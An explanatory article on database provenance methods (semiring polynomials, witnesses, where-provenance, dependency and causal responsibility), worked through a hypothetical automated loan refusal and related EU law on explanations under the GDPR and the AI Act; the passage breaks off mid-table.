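# Formal provenance for reconstructing decisions that involve AI

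## A credit refusal made of data, a rule and a learned score

Provenance is information about which inputs and steps produced an output, such as a number, a table or a decision. Database researchers have defined it exactly for query results, and workflow systems, which run chains of processing steps, log what each step consumed and produced. Both approaches started from computations in which a person had written every step. Decisions about loans, benefits and job applications now often combine such steps with a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from past examples rather than line-by-line instructions. How much provenance can still help reconstruct such decisions is a hard question, and a small loan application shows where the difficulty begins.

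### The decision

Ana applies for a loan from a lender in the EU. No employee looks at her application before the lender answers. The lender holds six records (table rows, called "tuples" in database papers) relevant to her. Amounts are in thousands.

| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| a | Ana's application, income 30 |
| c1 | An account matched to Ana, balance 4 |
| c2 | An account matched to Ana, balance 9; it belongs to a namesake |
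| m1 | A missed payment on c1, from one credit bureau |
| m2 | The same missed payment on c1, from another bureau |
| m3 | A missed payment on c2 |

A query is a formal instruction for computing a new table from existing ones. The lender's query flags anyone who has an account with a missed payment. It looks for an application, an account and a report that belong together, and for Ana it finds three such combinations: a with c1 and m1, a with c1 and m2, and a with c2 and m3. The output is only a single flag on Ana's name, but a provenance polynomial, an algebraic notation from database theory, records all three combinations. Two more queries add up the balances, which gives a debt of 13, and count the reports, which gives 3 missed payments.

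These totals go to the learned model, together with Ana's income:

z = 1.6 + 0.02 · income − 0.1 · debt − 0.3 · missed payments

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line squeezes z into the range between 0 and 1, so that the lender can read p as the chance that the applicant will repay. Statisticians call this kind of model a logistic regression. Its four numbers (1.6, 0.02, −0.1 and −0.3) come from training, which adjusts them until p fits the repayment records of past loans as well as possible. Nobody at the lender chose to lower z by 0.3 for each missed payment. Commercial scoring models can be far larger, but this one is small enough to check by hand. For Ana, z = 1.6 + 0.6 − 1.3 − 0.9 = 0, and p = 0.50.

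The last part is a rule, a condition with a consequence, which a person did write: refuse any flagged applicant whose p is below 0.6. Ana has the flag and scores 0.50, so the lender refuses her.

Two things are wrong with the data. One late payment counts twice because two bureaus reported it, and someone else's account is in the total. The errors do not matter equally:

| Data | Debt | Missed payments | z | p | Outcome under the rule |
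|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the lender had it | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 | Refused |
| Without the duplicate m2 | 13 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.57 | Refused |
| Without the namesake's c2 and m3 | 4 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.77 | Not refused |
| Without m2, c2 and m3 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.82 | Not refused |

Removing only the duplicate would not change the outcome for Ana. Removing the namesake's account and the report that depends on it puts her well over the approval threshold. The flag stays on in all four rows because Ana did pay late once on c1. An auditor who checked only the flag would find it correct and might not check anything else.

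### What an investigator may ask

Suppose Ana complains, and somebody has to work out what happened. There are at least six things to find out.

- Which records did the lender use? All six went into the score, though any one of the three combinations would have been enough for the flag.
- Which rule fired? The investigator needs the wording in force on that day. With a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.6 the same score would have passed.
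- Which version of the model scored her? Lenders retrain their models, and the numbers shift. A version that took off 0.2 per missed payment would have given Ana 0.57 on identical data.
- Why was the score 0.50? In this model the answer is a sum with four terms. In a model with millions of numbers the sum still exists but explains nothing to a person, which is why people turn to post hoc explanations, accounts that someone computes afterwards by probing the model. There is also a deeper "why", namely why the training procedure arrived at −0.3, and that leads back to other people's loans.
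- Would corrected data have changed the outcome? The table above answers this, but only because the model is available to run again. Such a rerun of a recorded step, on its recorded inputs or on altered ones, is a replay.
- Can anyone trust the record itself? The lender wrote it, and the lender has an interest in how the complaint ends. A log may also be honest and still too thin, for instance if the import software dropped the field that named the bureau, so that m1 and m2 look like two late payments.

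Ana mostly wants to know about the records and whether a correction would help. The lender's own auditors would start with the rule and the model version, while a court or a data protection authority has to consider trust. The law determines what each of them can insist on.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

In the EU, Ana's main legal ground is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the 2016 law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect them legally or similarly seriously. This right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A lender would probably rely on the contract or consent exception, and would then owe the applicant human intervention, a chance to state her view and a way to contest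 the decision. One of the regulation's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so Ana's case is close to what the legislators had in mind.

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives a person who faces such a decision the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Academics long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation because, as *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) recounts, the GDPR mentions an explanation only in its recitals. The EU Court of Justice settled the question in favour of the right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025).

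The facts resemble Ana's. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract at 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, the firm cited trade secrecy. It sent her a score that showed very good credit standing and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. It is hard to see how that calculation could have led to the refusal, and the Vienna court that handled the case saw clear signs that the information did not match the facts.

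That court had appointed an expert, who listed the minimum information the firm should disclose: CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted the firm to disclose scores it had computed under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

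The Court of Justice held that the person may demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. It did not adopt the list as its standard. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the process is enough. The person must be able to understand which of her data were used in the decision, and the complexity of the system does not excuse a failure to explain.

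A complete trace of Ana's refusal, with every record, query and intermediate sum, would fail the test if the lender simply sent it to her, because the judges found that kind of step-by-step description inadequate. But the word "actually" means that the lender has to explain the calculation that ran, and without a record of that calculation it can at best offer a plausible account, which is what CK received. The Court added that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how the "actual" profiling, if the Vienna court establishes that it took place, reached its different result.

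The judges also suggested that an adequate explanation might tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The lender could write to Ana that she would have been approved with an income of 51. This would be true (z would be 0.42 and p just over 0.60), short and easy to follow, but it would not tell her that a stranger's debt is in her file. Two other parts of the judgment protect her against this. She must be able to tell which data the lender used, and she has the general right of access in the opening words of Article 15(1), which the Court named as the proper route for checking whether personal data are correct. Ana needs both, because she can object to c2 only once she has seen it.

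However, c2 is the namesake's personal data. A company that believes the information contains other people's data or trade secrets must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests case by case. The Court therefore rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. So a judge may end up with the fullest version of a decision's provenance, while the person concerned gets a shorter account that the judge can compare with it.

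Writing that shorter account well is difficult. State and colleagues showed legal experts several post hoc explanations of an automated credit decision and collected nine valid questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not identify any one method that complied with the GDPR. The sample was small, and the team designed the study before the Court ruled.

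Ana's lender does its own scoring, but often a separate company does it, as in CK's case. The lender could then say that it only received a number, and the scoring company could say that it decided nothing. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held in the 2023 SCHUFA case that the score itself counts as the automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract.

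### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

The GDPR does not tell companies what to record while a system runs. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk, does a little more. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, which include credit assessment according to the National Law Review. A lender with Ana's model might argue that the Act does not cover the model. The Act's definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, and it is debatable whether four numbers and a sum meet that definition. A lender with a larger scoring model would have a weaker argument.

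Under Article 12, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs should help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the company that uses the system monitor how it operates. Explaining a decision to the person it affects is not among these purposes. The article sets minimum contents for certain biometric systems, and otherwise asks for a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose. A credit log with a time stamp, an applicant number and a score might or might not satisfy this requirement, but it would not show that c2 was in the total.

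Technical standards could fill the gap, but they are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, has been published and the rest are still in development. The documentation duties are more relevant to model versions. The European Commission's *Recital 71* of the AI Act (not the GDPR recital with the same number) calls for up-to-date documentation of the algorithms, the data and the training, testing and validation processes.

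The AI Act has its own right to an explanation. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, entitles people to clear and meaningful explanations if a company bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and that decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover "the role of the AI system" in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". For Ana, that would mean separating the effect of the score from the effects of the flag and the threshold.

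The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. A commentary by AlgoSoc concludes that it matters only where the GDPR provides no right to an explanation. If a loan officer had weighed Ana's score against other factors before refusing her, the decision might no longer rest solely on automated processing, but Article 86 could still apply.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union's amending law of 8 July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of Article 12 for Annex III systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, which has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date that Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium) gave consumers in *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025). But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among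 those postponed until December 2027. It is unclear whether Ana could rely on Article 86 before then, so the GDPR is her more secure legal basis.

Even after that date, many lenders may be exempt. The amended Article 111 exempts private operators whose systems were in use before the new rules apply, unless the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, the exemption covers both Article 86 and the logging duty, so a lender could keep its current model for years without having to comply with either. If the lender retrains the model and only the four numbers change, the parties can argue about whether that is a change of design, and they will need a record of the model's versions to do so.

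## Why, how and where: provenance inside a database

Provenance can explain the flag on Ana's name more exactly than any other part of her refusal, because an ordinary database query produced the flag. The query finds the three combinations with a join, which matches records that share a value. A projection then keeps only the applicant's name and merges the resulting identical rows into one flag.

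Ana's application, record a, belongs to all three combinations, so tracking it would not tell an investigator much. The five records left to track are the accounts c1 and c2 and the reports m1, m2 and m3. Database researchers have several ways of describing what such records contributed. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) defines the main ones for the same class of queries, which makes them easy to compare.

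### Lineage and witnesses

Lineage is the set of all input records that contributed to an output. Yingwei Cui and colleagues defined it for data warehouses, one operation at a time. The lineage of an output record is the largest selection of input records that meets two conditions. First, the operation, run on the selection alone, must produce that output record and no other. Second, the operation must still produce something if any selected record is the only one left from its table, which excludes records that contributed nothing. For a query with several operations, one traces back through them in turn and collects the records.

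The lineage of Ana's flag is {c1, c2, m1, m2, m3}. An auditor with this list would at least see c2 and could ask whose account it is. But the list does not show that m3 goes with c2 rather than c1, or that two records would have been enough for the flag.

Why-provenance, which Peter Buneman and colleagues introduced, keeps this information. A witness is any part of the database that is enough to produce the output. Of the 32 possible selections from Ana's five records, 17 are witnesses, including the full set, and in a large database the number can grow exponentially. Why-provenance therefore keeps only the witnesses that the query itself puts together:

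{c1, m1}, {c1, m2}, {c2, m3}

Cheney and colleagues call this the witness basis. They proved that every witness contains a member of the basis, so these three sets represent all 17. The proof covers queries built from selection (keeping the rows that meet a condition), projection, join, union and renaming. Adding records to the database never removes results from these queries, which textbooks call positive queries.

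The witnesses also show that removing the flag would require breaking all three of them, for instance by deleting c1 and c2, or by deleting all the reports. Deleting c2 and m3 leaves two witnesses intact, so the flag stays. This is easy to see with five records, but finding the smallest set of deletions that removes a flag is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Deciding which of the records caused the flag requires further definitions.

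A witness is minimal if it contains no smaller witness. All three of Ana's witnesses are minimal, so the distinction makes no difference yet, but it will once somebody writes the query differently.

### Annotating records with a semiring

Witnesses do not show how often a record was used or in how many ways. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) filled this gap in *Provenance Semirings* after noticing a similarity between existing methods for counting duplicate rows, handling records that might be missing, working with probabilities and computing lineage. Each method had its own annotations, but all four combined them one way for joins and another way for union and projection.

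This pattern fits an algebraic structure called a commutative semiring, which is a set of values with two operations, + and ·, and two special values, 0 and 1. Order and grouping don't affect the result of either operation. Adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, multiplying by 0 gives 0, and x·(y + z) equals x·y + x·z. A semiring need not have subtraction or division. The whole numbers from 0 upwards form a commutative semiring, and so do the two truth values, with "or" as + and "and" as ·.

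A query then handles annotations as follows:

1. Every record in the input tables has an annotation. A record that is not there has the annotation 0.
2. Where a join puts two records together, their annotations multiply.
3. Where a union or a projection merges identical rows, the annotations add up.
4. Where the query selects rows by a condition, the annotation is multiplied by 1 if the row meets the condition and by 0 if it does not.

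Green and colleagues also showed that the usual laws for rearranging queries, such as the law that a join distributes over a union, hold for annotated tables exactly when the annotations form a commutative semiring.

If each record's annotation is simply its own name, the result is a provenance polynomial. For Ana, the join multiplies:

| Row after the join | Annotation |
|---|---|
| Ana, c1, m1 | c1·m1 |
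| Ana, c1, m2 | c1·m2 |
| Ana, c2, m3 | c2·m3 |

The projection merges the rows and adds the annotations, so the flag ends up with

c1·m1 + c1·m2 + c2·m3.

This is its how-provenance, where · stands for joint use and + for alternatives. If the application were included, each term would also contain the factor a. Setting a to 1, the annotation for data that is always available, would restore the shorter form. In other polynomials, a term may have a coefficient, such as 2·r·s, when two derivations use the same records, or an exponent, such as s², when one derivation uses a record twice.

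An investigator who has the polynomial can get the other notions from it. Dropping coefficients and exponents and reading each term as a set gives the witness basis, and putting all the sets together gives the lineage. Cheney and colleagues proved that this works for every positive query. There is no general way back, since the lineage of Ana's flag would be the same if m3 were a report on c1 and c2 had its own late payment in m2. (Readers of the 2007 paper should know that its "why-provenance" is what Cheney and colleagues call lineage.)

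### Evaluating the polynomial instead of rerunning the query

The main theorem of Green and colleagues concerns positive queries. Take any such query q, any commutative semiring K, and any assignment v of values from K to the input records. There are two ways to get an annotated result. One is to run q on the records with their K-values attached. The other is to run q once on the same tables with names as annotations, and then to replace each name in the resulting polynomials by its K-value and do the arithmetic in K. The theorem guarantees that both give the same annotation for every output record:

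q(R) = Eval_v(q(R̄))

Here R is the table annotated with K-values, R̄ is the same table annotated with names, and Eval_v replaces the names with their K-values and then does the arithmetic.

Replacing names by values preserves sums and products, which makes it what mathematicians call a homomorphism. A positive query only adds and multiplies annotations, so replacing the names before or after the query gives the same result. Conversely, any change of annotations that gives the same result before or after every positive query must be a homomorphism.

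One stored polynomial can therefore answer many questions. The values below are invented, except in the first two rows, which use only the records as they stand.

| Question about Ana's flag | Meaning of + and · | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it stand without m3? | or, and | m3 false, the rest true | true |
| How many derivations does it have? | ordinary + and × | every record 1 | 3 |
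| Who may know of it? | lower level, higher level | c1 staff; m1 and m2 auditors; c2 and m3 court only | auditors |
| What is the cheapest way to establish it? | smaller, sum | c1 and c2 cost 1; m1 and m3 cost 5; m2 costs 2 | 3 |
| How confident can one be in the best derivation? | larger, product | c1 0.9; c2 0.4; each report 0.9 | 0.81 |

In the third row, a join takes the higher clearance level of its two records because a person needs clearance for both. A person who can see one derivation does not need to see the others, so an auditor can confirm the flag from c1 and m1 without opening the namesake's account. Setting c1 to 0 in the polynomial leaves c2·m3, so the namesake's late payment would still trigger the flag if Ana had none of her own.

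The last row is not the probability that the flag is right. The terms c1·m1 and c1·m2 share the record c1, so they are not independent. Cheney and colleagues give an example from Trio, a database system for uncertain data. A travel agency's record is correct with probability 0.7, and the records of two of its tours with 0.6 and 0.5. The chance that the agency offers at least one of the tours is 0.7 · 0.8 = 0.56. Treating the two agency-and-tour pairs as independent gives 0.623. The provenance expression shows the shared record, and Trio uses it to get the right figure. For complicated expressions, the exact calculation can be too slow to be practical. *Provenance and Probabilities in Relational Databases* (Senellart, 2017) reviews ways around this.

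All of this requires the polynomial. A system can build it while the query runs, which takes time and space. ProvSQL, Senellart's add-on for the database system PostgreSQL, builds its annotations this way. A system can also work out the provenance later from the query, its result and the source data, but only if the source data still exists. Suppose the lender responds to Ana's complaint by rightly removing c2 from her file. Unless it kept the old version or stored the polynomial, it can no longer show how the refusal came about.

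### Where a value was copied from

Where-provenance works on cells instead of records. The where-provenance of an output value is the input cell or cells from which the query copied it. If Ana's file shows a balance of 9, the where-provenance of the 9 is the balance cell of c2, which is the place to look for the error.

The debt of 13 has no where-provenance, because the query calculated it and no input cell contains it. The same is true of the word "flagged" if the query simply writes it into the output.

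Ana's name on the flag does have where-provenance, but it depends on how the query is written. If the query takes the name from the application, the source is the name cell of a. If it takes the name from the accounts table, the sources are the name cells of c1 and c2, and the one in c2 holds her namesake's name. Both versions return the same flag on every database. DBNotes, a system that carries users' notes along with the data they are attached to, has a setting that avoids this dependence by collecting the sources from all equivalent queries. There are infinitely many such queries, but its designers proved that a finite number of them is enough.

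Cheney and colleagues proved that each source cell lies in a record in the lineage. They also proved that no semiring can express where-provenance. Their counterexample is a record whose two fields, A and B, both contain 1. A query that swaps the field names returns an identical-looking record with the same annotation in every semiring, but each value now comes from the other cell. A lender that wants both kinds of provenance therefore has to record each one.

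### Provenance for totals

The debt and the number of missed payments behind Ana's score are aggregates, values that a query computes from many records. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) showed that annotations on whole records cannot track the provenance of such values.

Their argument is easiest to follow with a maximum. Suppose a query returns Ana's largest balance, which is 9 with c2 in the database and 4 without it. An output row with the value 4 would need an annotation that is false when both accounts are there and true when only c1 is. But an expression made of + and · never goes from true to false when a record is added. Sums lead to a similar contradiction. One could allow subtraction or "not" and list every possible total in its own row, but 20 accounts could then need about a million rows.

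The solution is to annotate the values as well. Ana's debt becomes a formal sum:

c1⊗4 + c2⊗9

The sign ⊗ attaches an annotation to a number. Terms with the same annotation can be merged by adding their numbers, terms with the same number can be merged by adding their annotations, and a term annotated with 0, such as 0⊗9, adds nothing. With both records set to 1, the expression becomes 1⊗4 + 1⊗9 = 1⊗13, or 13. Setting c2 to 0 deletes it and leaves 4. If a faulty import had loaded c2 twice, setting it to 2 would give 22.

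The number of missed payments works in the same way, except that each report counts only together with its account:

(c1·m1)⊗1 + (c1·m2)⊗1 + (c2·m3)⊗1 = 3

Setting c2 to 0 therefore corrects both of the model's inputs, the debt to 4 and the missed payments to 2. Amsterdamer and colleagues proved that evaluating the formal sum always gives the same result as changing the annotations first and then adding up. The expressions grow only polynomially with the size of the database.

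When a lender computes totals for all its applicants at once, Ana should have one row however many accounts she has. Her row therefore gets the annotation δ(c1 + c2), where δ turns every positive count into 1 and leaves 0 as it is. Sums also need annotations that can be turned into counts. With plain truth values, true⊗4 + true⊗4 = (true or true)⊗4 = true⊗4, so two accounts with a balance of 4 each would add up to a debt of 4 instead of 8. Minima and maxima do not have this problem.

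A total can also decide whether a row appears. If the lender flags anyone whose debt exceeds 10, the flag depends on the values of c1 and c2. The annotation therefore includes the whole comparison, [c1⊗4 + c2⊗9 > 10], which can be evaluated once those values are set. If c1 is 1 and c2 is 0, the comparison becomes 4 > 10, which is false, and the flag disappears.

### How far the guarantee reaches

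The theorem of 2007 covers positive queries, and researchers have extended it to other kinds of query under various conditions.

| Queries | What is guaranteed | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Positive queries | Evaluating the polynomial gives the same result as running the query on annotated records | The annotations form a commutative semiring |
| Positive queries with sums, counts, minima or maxima | The same for formal sums | A sum turns into an ordinary number only if the annotations can be turned into counts |
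| Positive queries with recursion | The same for infinite sums | Infinite sums must have a value |
| First-order logic, which includes "not" | The same for polynomials over present and absent facts | The set of individuals is finite, and absent facts have annotations of their own |
| Any query | For each selection of input records, whether the output appears | None for the definition, but a fast method may not exist |

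In every case the guarantee applies to the query as written and the records as stored. The polynomial contains c2 because the table assigns c2 to Ana. m1 and m2 count as alternatives even though they report the same late payment, because the algebra works with records, not the events behind them.

### The same query in other words

Suppose a programmer at the lender writes the flag query carelessly, so that it asks for an account with a missed payment and then, once more, for a missed payment on that account. It flags the same people on every database. Its provenance is different:

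| | Original query | Redundant query |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | c1·m1 + c1·m2 + c2·m3 | c1·m1² + 2·c1·m1·m2 + c1·m2² + c2·m3² |
| Derivations | 3 | 5 |
| Witness basis | {c1, m1}, {c1, m2}, {c2, m3} | the same sets and {c1, m1, m2} |
| Minimal witnesses | {c1, m1}, {c1, m2}, {c2, m3} | {c1, m1}, {c1, m2}, {c2, m3} |

Cheney and colleagues proved that minimal witnesses are the same for all equivalent positive queries. Lineage is the same in this example, but it can differ between equivalent queries. If a query lists the reports, the lineage of the row for m1 is {m1}. If it first joins the reports table to itself on the account and then keeps only the first copy's columns, the output is unchanged, but the lineage of that row becomes {m1, m2}.

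Database software routinely rearranges queries to make them faster. Many of these changes leave the polynomial the same because they follow the laws that led Green and colleagues to semirings. Adding or removing a redundant join does not follow those laws and can change the polynomial. If an auditor finds five derivations where an earlier report had three, the cause may be a software update rather than new data, so a stored polynomial is of limited use without the exact query that produced it. Anyone who needs an answer that does not depend on how the query is written can use minimal witnesses, but these lose the counts.

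### Recursion

Some queries call themselves. Suppose the lender also checks whether applicants have ties to a defaulter through a chain of guarantors. The rule might be that X has a tie to Y if X guarantees Y, or if X has a tie to some Z who has a tie to Y. Now suppose that a faulty record s lists a man as his own guarantor. His tie to himself follows from s, and also from s used twice, and so on without end. If v stands for the provenance of that tie, then

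v = s + v², and so v = s + s² + 2s³ + 5s⁴ + 14s⁵ + …

The sum is infinite, but the equation on the left describes it completely. Green and colleagues proved that the theorem carries over to such sums if the annotations come from a semiring in which infinite sums have a value. *Fagin's Theorem for Semiring Turing Machines* (2025) gives truth values and the counting numbers extended by infinity as examples. The faulty record then has a sensible reading in each semiring. As a truth value the tie is true, its number of derivations is infinite, and its lowest-weight derivation has the same weight as s, because every further use only adds weight.

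### Difference and negation

Suppose the lender exempts people who have an open dispute with a credit bureau, and a record d shows that Ana has one. The query now subtracts applicants with a dispute from those flagged, so adding a record can remove a result. The operations + and · cannot express this either.

The older notions handle subtraction crudely. In Cui's definition, the lineage of a flag that survives the subtraction contains the entire disputes table, including everyone else's disputes. Trio records only where the flag came from and leaves the disputes out. Someone who wants to know why the exemption did not apply therefore gets too much data from Cui's lineage and no explanation from Trio's.

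Boolean provenance, which Senellart defines for any query, is a function that takes a subset of the input records and returns whether the output appears. For Ana's flag, it is ((c1 and m1) or (c1 and m2) or (c2 and m3)) and not d. Two queries are equivalent if and only if they have the same Boolean provenance on every database, so rewriting a query as an equivalent one doesn't change its Boolean provenance. However, Boolean provenance doesn't record the number of derivations, and the definition doesn't provide a way to compute it.

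Another approach adds a kind of subtraction to the semiring, called the monus and written ⊖. On counts, it is ordinary subtraction that stops at 0. Ana's flag has three derivations and she has one dispute, so 3 ⊖ 1 = 2 and she keeps the flag despite the dispute, unless the query merges duplicates before subtracting. Senellart points out that multiplication does not always distribute over ⊖, so two very similar queries may get different provenance, and that polynomials are no longer the most general annotation. Amsterdamer and colleagues used their formal sums to define a difference in which any dispute removes the flag completely, while a flag without a dispute keeps its full polynomial. This is closer to what a lender would mean by an exemption, though the researchers did not expect their definition to be final.

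Grädel and Tannen (2018), in *Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking*, took the most thorough approach. They give names to absent facts as well as present ones. If d stands for "Ana has a dispute on file", then d̄ stands for "Ana has no dispute on file", and d·d̄ = 0 because both cannot hold. Any "not" in a query moves inwards until it applies only to single facts. Ana's flag becomes

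(c1·m1 + c1·m2 + c2·m3)·d̄

and since she does have a dispute, d̄ is 0 and the flag goes. With these paired names, the homomorphism property holds for the whole of first-order logic, the language of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some", provided that the set of individuals is finite.

An absence can now have a price, a confidence or an access level like any other fact. For instance, the lender may be less sure that no dispute exists than that a payment was late. An investigator can also leave a fact open by keeping both d and d̄ in the polynomial, and see under what conditions the flag would stand. Combining negation with other features is still a research topic in 2026. *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (2026) concerns conditions on totals, which the query language SQL expresses with the keyword HAVING, and *Containment of Conjunctive Queries with Negative Information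 over Semirings* (2026) concerns comparisons between queries.

### Answers that are missing

Ana wants to know why she is not among the approved applicants. The polynomials of the answers in the result do not explain her absence. *PUG* (Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic, 2018) presents a system based on the observation that asking why an answer is missing from a query's result is the same as asking why it is present in the result of the negated query.

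Their example is a table of train connections and a query for pairs of cities that have no direct train but can be reached with exactly one change. Seattle to New York is not in the result. The database contains four cities, so there are four possible places to change, and the system returns a graph of four failed attempts with the reason for each. The attempt via Washington fails because there is no train from Seattle to Washington and none from Washington to New York. The system considers only values that occur in the database or the query, since otherwise the list of failed attempts would be infinite. The list can still become very long.

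Other researchers give shorter answers. Some name the step of the query that dropped the missing row, and others look for records that would bring it back if added. For Ana, the first kind of answer would point to the threshold of 0.6, which is correct but does not help her much. The second kind would not help her, because she needs c2 and m3 removed, not new records added. As Lee and colleagues argue, a full list of failed attempts is better for finding errors because it also shows why each attempt failed.

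PUG covers queries that use selection, projection, join, union and difference, but not aggregates or recursion. It could explain why another applicant has no flag. But Ana's approval depends on two totals and on the score that a learned model computed from them, and no query in the lender's database contains the rule that turned 13 and 3 into 0.50.

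## Sufficient, necessary and relevant inputs

Someone who asks what produced the flag on Ana's name may want to know which records were sufficient, necessary or relevant. Each witness was sufficient to produce the flag: c1 with m1, c1 with m2, and c2 with m3. No single record was necessary, because at least one witness stays intact whichever of the five the lender deletes. All five were relevant, because changing any of them could have made a difference in combination with other changes.

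Mixing up these questions leads to mistakes. An auditor who learns that c2 was not necessary for the flag might ignore it, even though it was necessary for the refusal. Without the namesake's account, Ana would have scored 0.77.

### Marking everything that could matter

*Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (Cheney, Ahmed and Acar, 2007) defines a part of a query's output as dependent on a part of its input if changing the input part could change the output part. The idea comes from program slicing, a debugging technique that finds the parts of a program that could affect a given output. Dependency provenance links each output part to all the input parts it depends on.

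To define this, they give every part of the database its own colour, whether it is a cell, a record or a whole table. An annotated query F returns the usual result with a set of colours on each part of it. Two databases are equal except at c, written ≡_c, if they differ only inside parts that have the colour c. F is dependency-correct if, for every colour c and all coloured databases γ and γ′,

γ ≡_c γ′ implies F(γ) ≡_c F(γ′).

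So if someone changes only the cell with colour c, only the parts of the output that also have colour c can change. The definition does not specify their new values.

Their example uses three tables: proteins with their molecular weights, reactions, and a linking table that lists which proteins take part in which reaction. The query returns the average weight of the proteins in each reaction, and one average is negative, which is impossible. Two proteins take part in that reaction, one with a weight of 11.8 and one with a faulty entry of −700. (The paper prints the average as −338.2, but these two weights give −344.1.)

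Lineage would return five whole records here: two proteins, two rows of the linking table and one reaction. The dependency marking contains the two weights and the ID cells in all three tables, because the query compares IDs to decide which protein belongs to which reaction. The marking includes the IDs of proteins that aren't in the reaction, since a different ID could add them to it. The proteins' names stay unmarked because the query never reads them. Cheney and colleagues also call the reactions' names irrelevant, but the query as printed groups its results by reaction name. Giving two reactions the same name would merge their averages, so those names belong in the marking by the paper's definition.

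Ana's debt of 13 shows why the ID cells are useful. Its lineage lists only c1 and c2. Dependency provenance marks the two balances and also the cells that the lender's query compares to match accounts to people, the step that let in the namesake's account. It also marks the owner column for the entire accounts table, because changing the owner of any stranger's account to Ana would change her debt too.

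### Why the marking is often too large

Putting every colour on every part of the output is always dependency-correct, but it is useless. An investigator wants the smallest correct marking, and Cheney, Ahmed and Acar proved that no program can find it for every query.

No program can find the smallest marking for every query in the relational calculus, the logical language behind SQL. A query that returns the same result on every database needs no colours, so a program that found the smallest marking would also recognise these constant queries. It could then decide whether any two queries, e and e′, are equivalent by checking whether the query "e and e′ return the same result, or y is true" is constant, where y is an extra input. The answer to this query is always yes when y is true, so the query is constant exactly when the answer is also yes whenever y is false, which means that e and e′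 agree on every database. Logicians have proved that no program can decide equivalence for all relational calculus queries. Even for plain formulas of "and", "or" and "not", the smallest marking is intractable to compute.

They therefore developed two approximations, which may mark too much but never too little. The dynamic approximation passes colours along while the query runs. A sum gets the colours of everything in it, and an if-then-else gets the colours of the condition and of the branch that ran. When the query subtracts one table from another, the result gets every colour from both. This can be justified, since subtracting {1, 3} from {1, 2} leaves {2}, but would leave nothing if the 2 in {1, 2} were a 3, and two numbers if the 1 there were a 4. But a table minus itself is always empty, and the tracking still gives the empty result the table's colours.

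The static approximation uses only the query and the table definitions, so it marks columns instead of cells. If a query adds up column B for each value of column A, the analysis marks both columns as inputs to the totals. It always marks every column containing a cell that the dynamic analysis would mark, and it runs quickly because its running time does not depend on the amount of data. A system could therefore run it first and then track only the marked columns. The researchers got reasonable results from a prototype on small examples but had not tried large databases.

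With either method, an investigator can be sure that changing an unmarked cell alone would not have changed the result, but changing a marked cell might not have changed it either. Predicting the effect of a change requires more detail. In *Provenance Traces*, Cheney, Acar and Ahmed (2008) recorded every operation in a run, including the outcome of each condition. They proved that such a trace matches what happened and also explains how the query would behave on changed input. One can extract where-provenance, dependency provenance and semiring annotations from it. They did not expect traces to be practical for large databases and meant them as a standard for judging what other methods leave out.

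### Causes and responsibility

A marking with thousands of cells does not tell an investigator where to start. Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, therefore rank the records, using a definition of causes that they adapted from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. The investigator first decides which records are possible causes (endogenous) and which to take as given (exogenous). For a possible cause t:

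- t is a counterfactual cause if the answer disappears when one deletes t alone.
- t is an actual cause if there is a set Γ of other possible causes such that the answer survives the deletion of Γ but disappears when one then deletes t as well. Γ is called a contingency set.

The responsibility of a record t is 1 / (1 + the size of its smallest contingency set). It is 1 for a counterfactual cause and 0 for a record that is not a cause.

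Ana's application a is best taken as given. As a possible cause it would have a responsibility of 1, which is true but no help. For the other five records, the flag's provenance polynomial c1·m1 + c1·m2 + c2·m3 gives these values:

| Record | Smallest contingency sets | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | {c2} or {m3} | 1/2 |
| c2 | {c1} | 1/2 |
| m3 | {c1} | 1/2 |
| m1 | {m2, c2} or {m2, m3} | 1/3 |
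| m2 | {m1, c2} or {m1, m3} | 1/3 |

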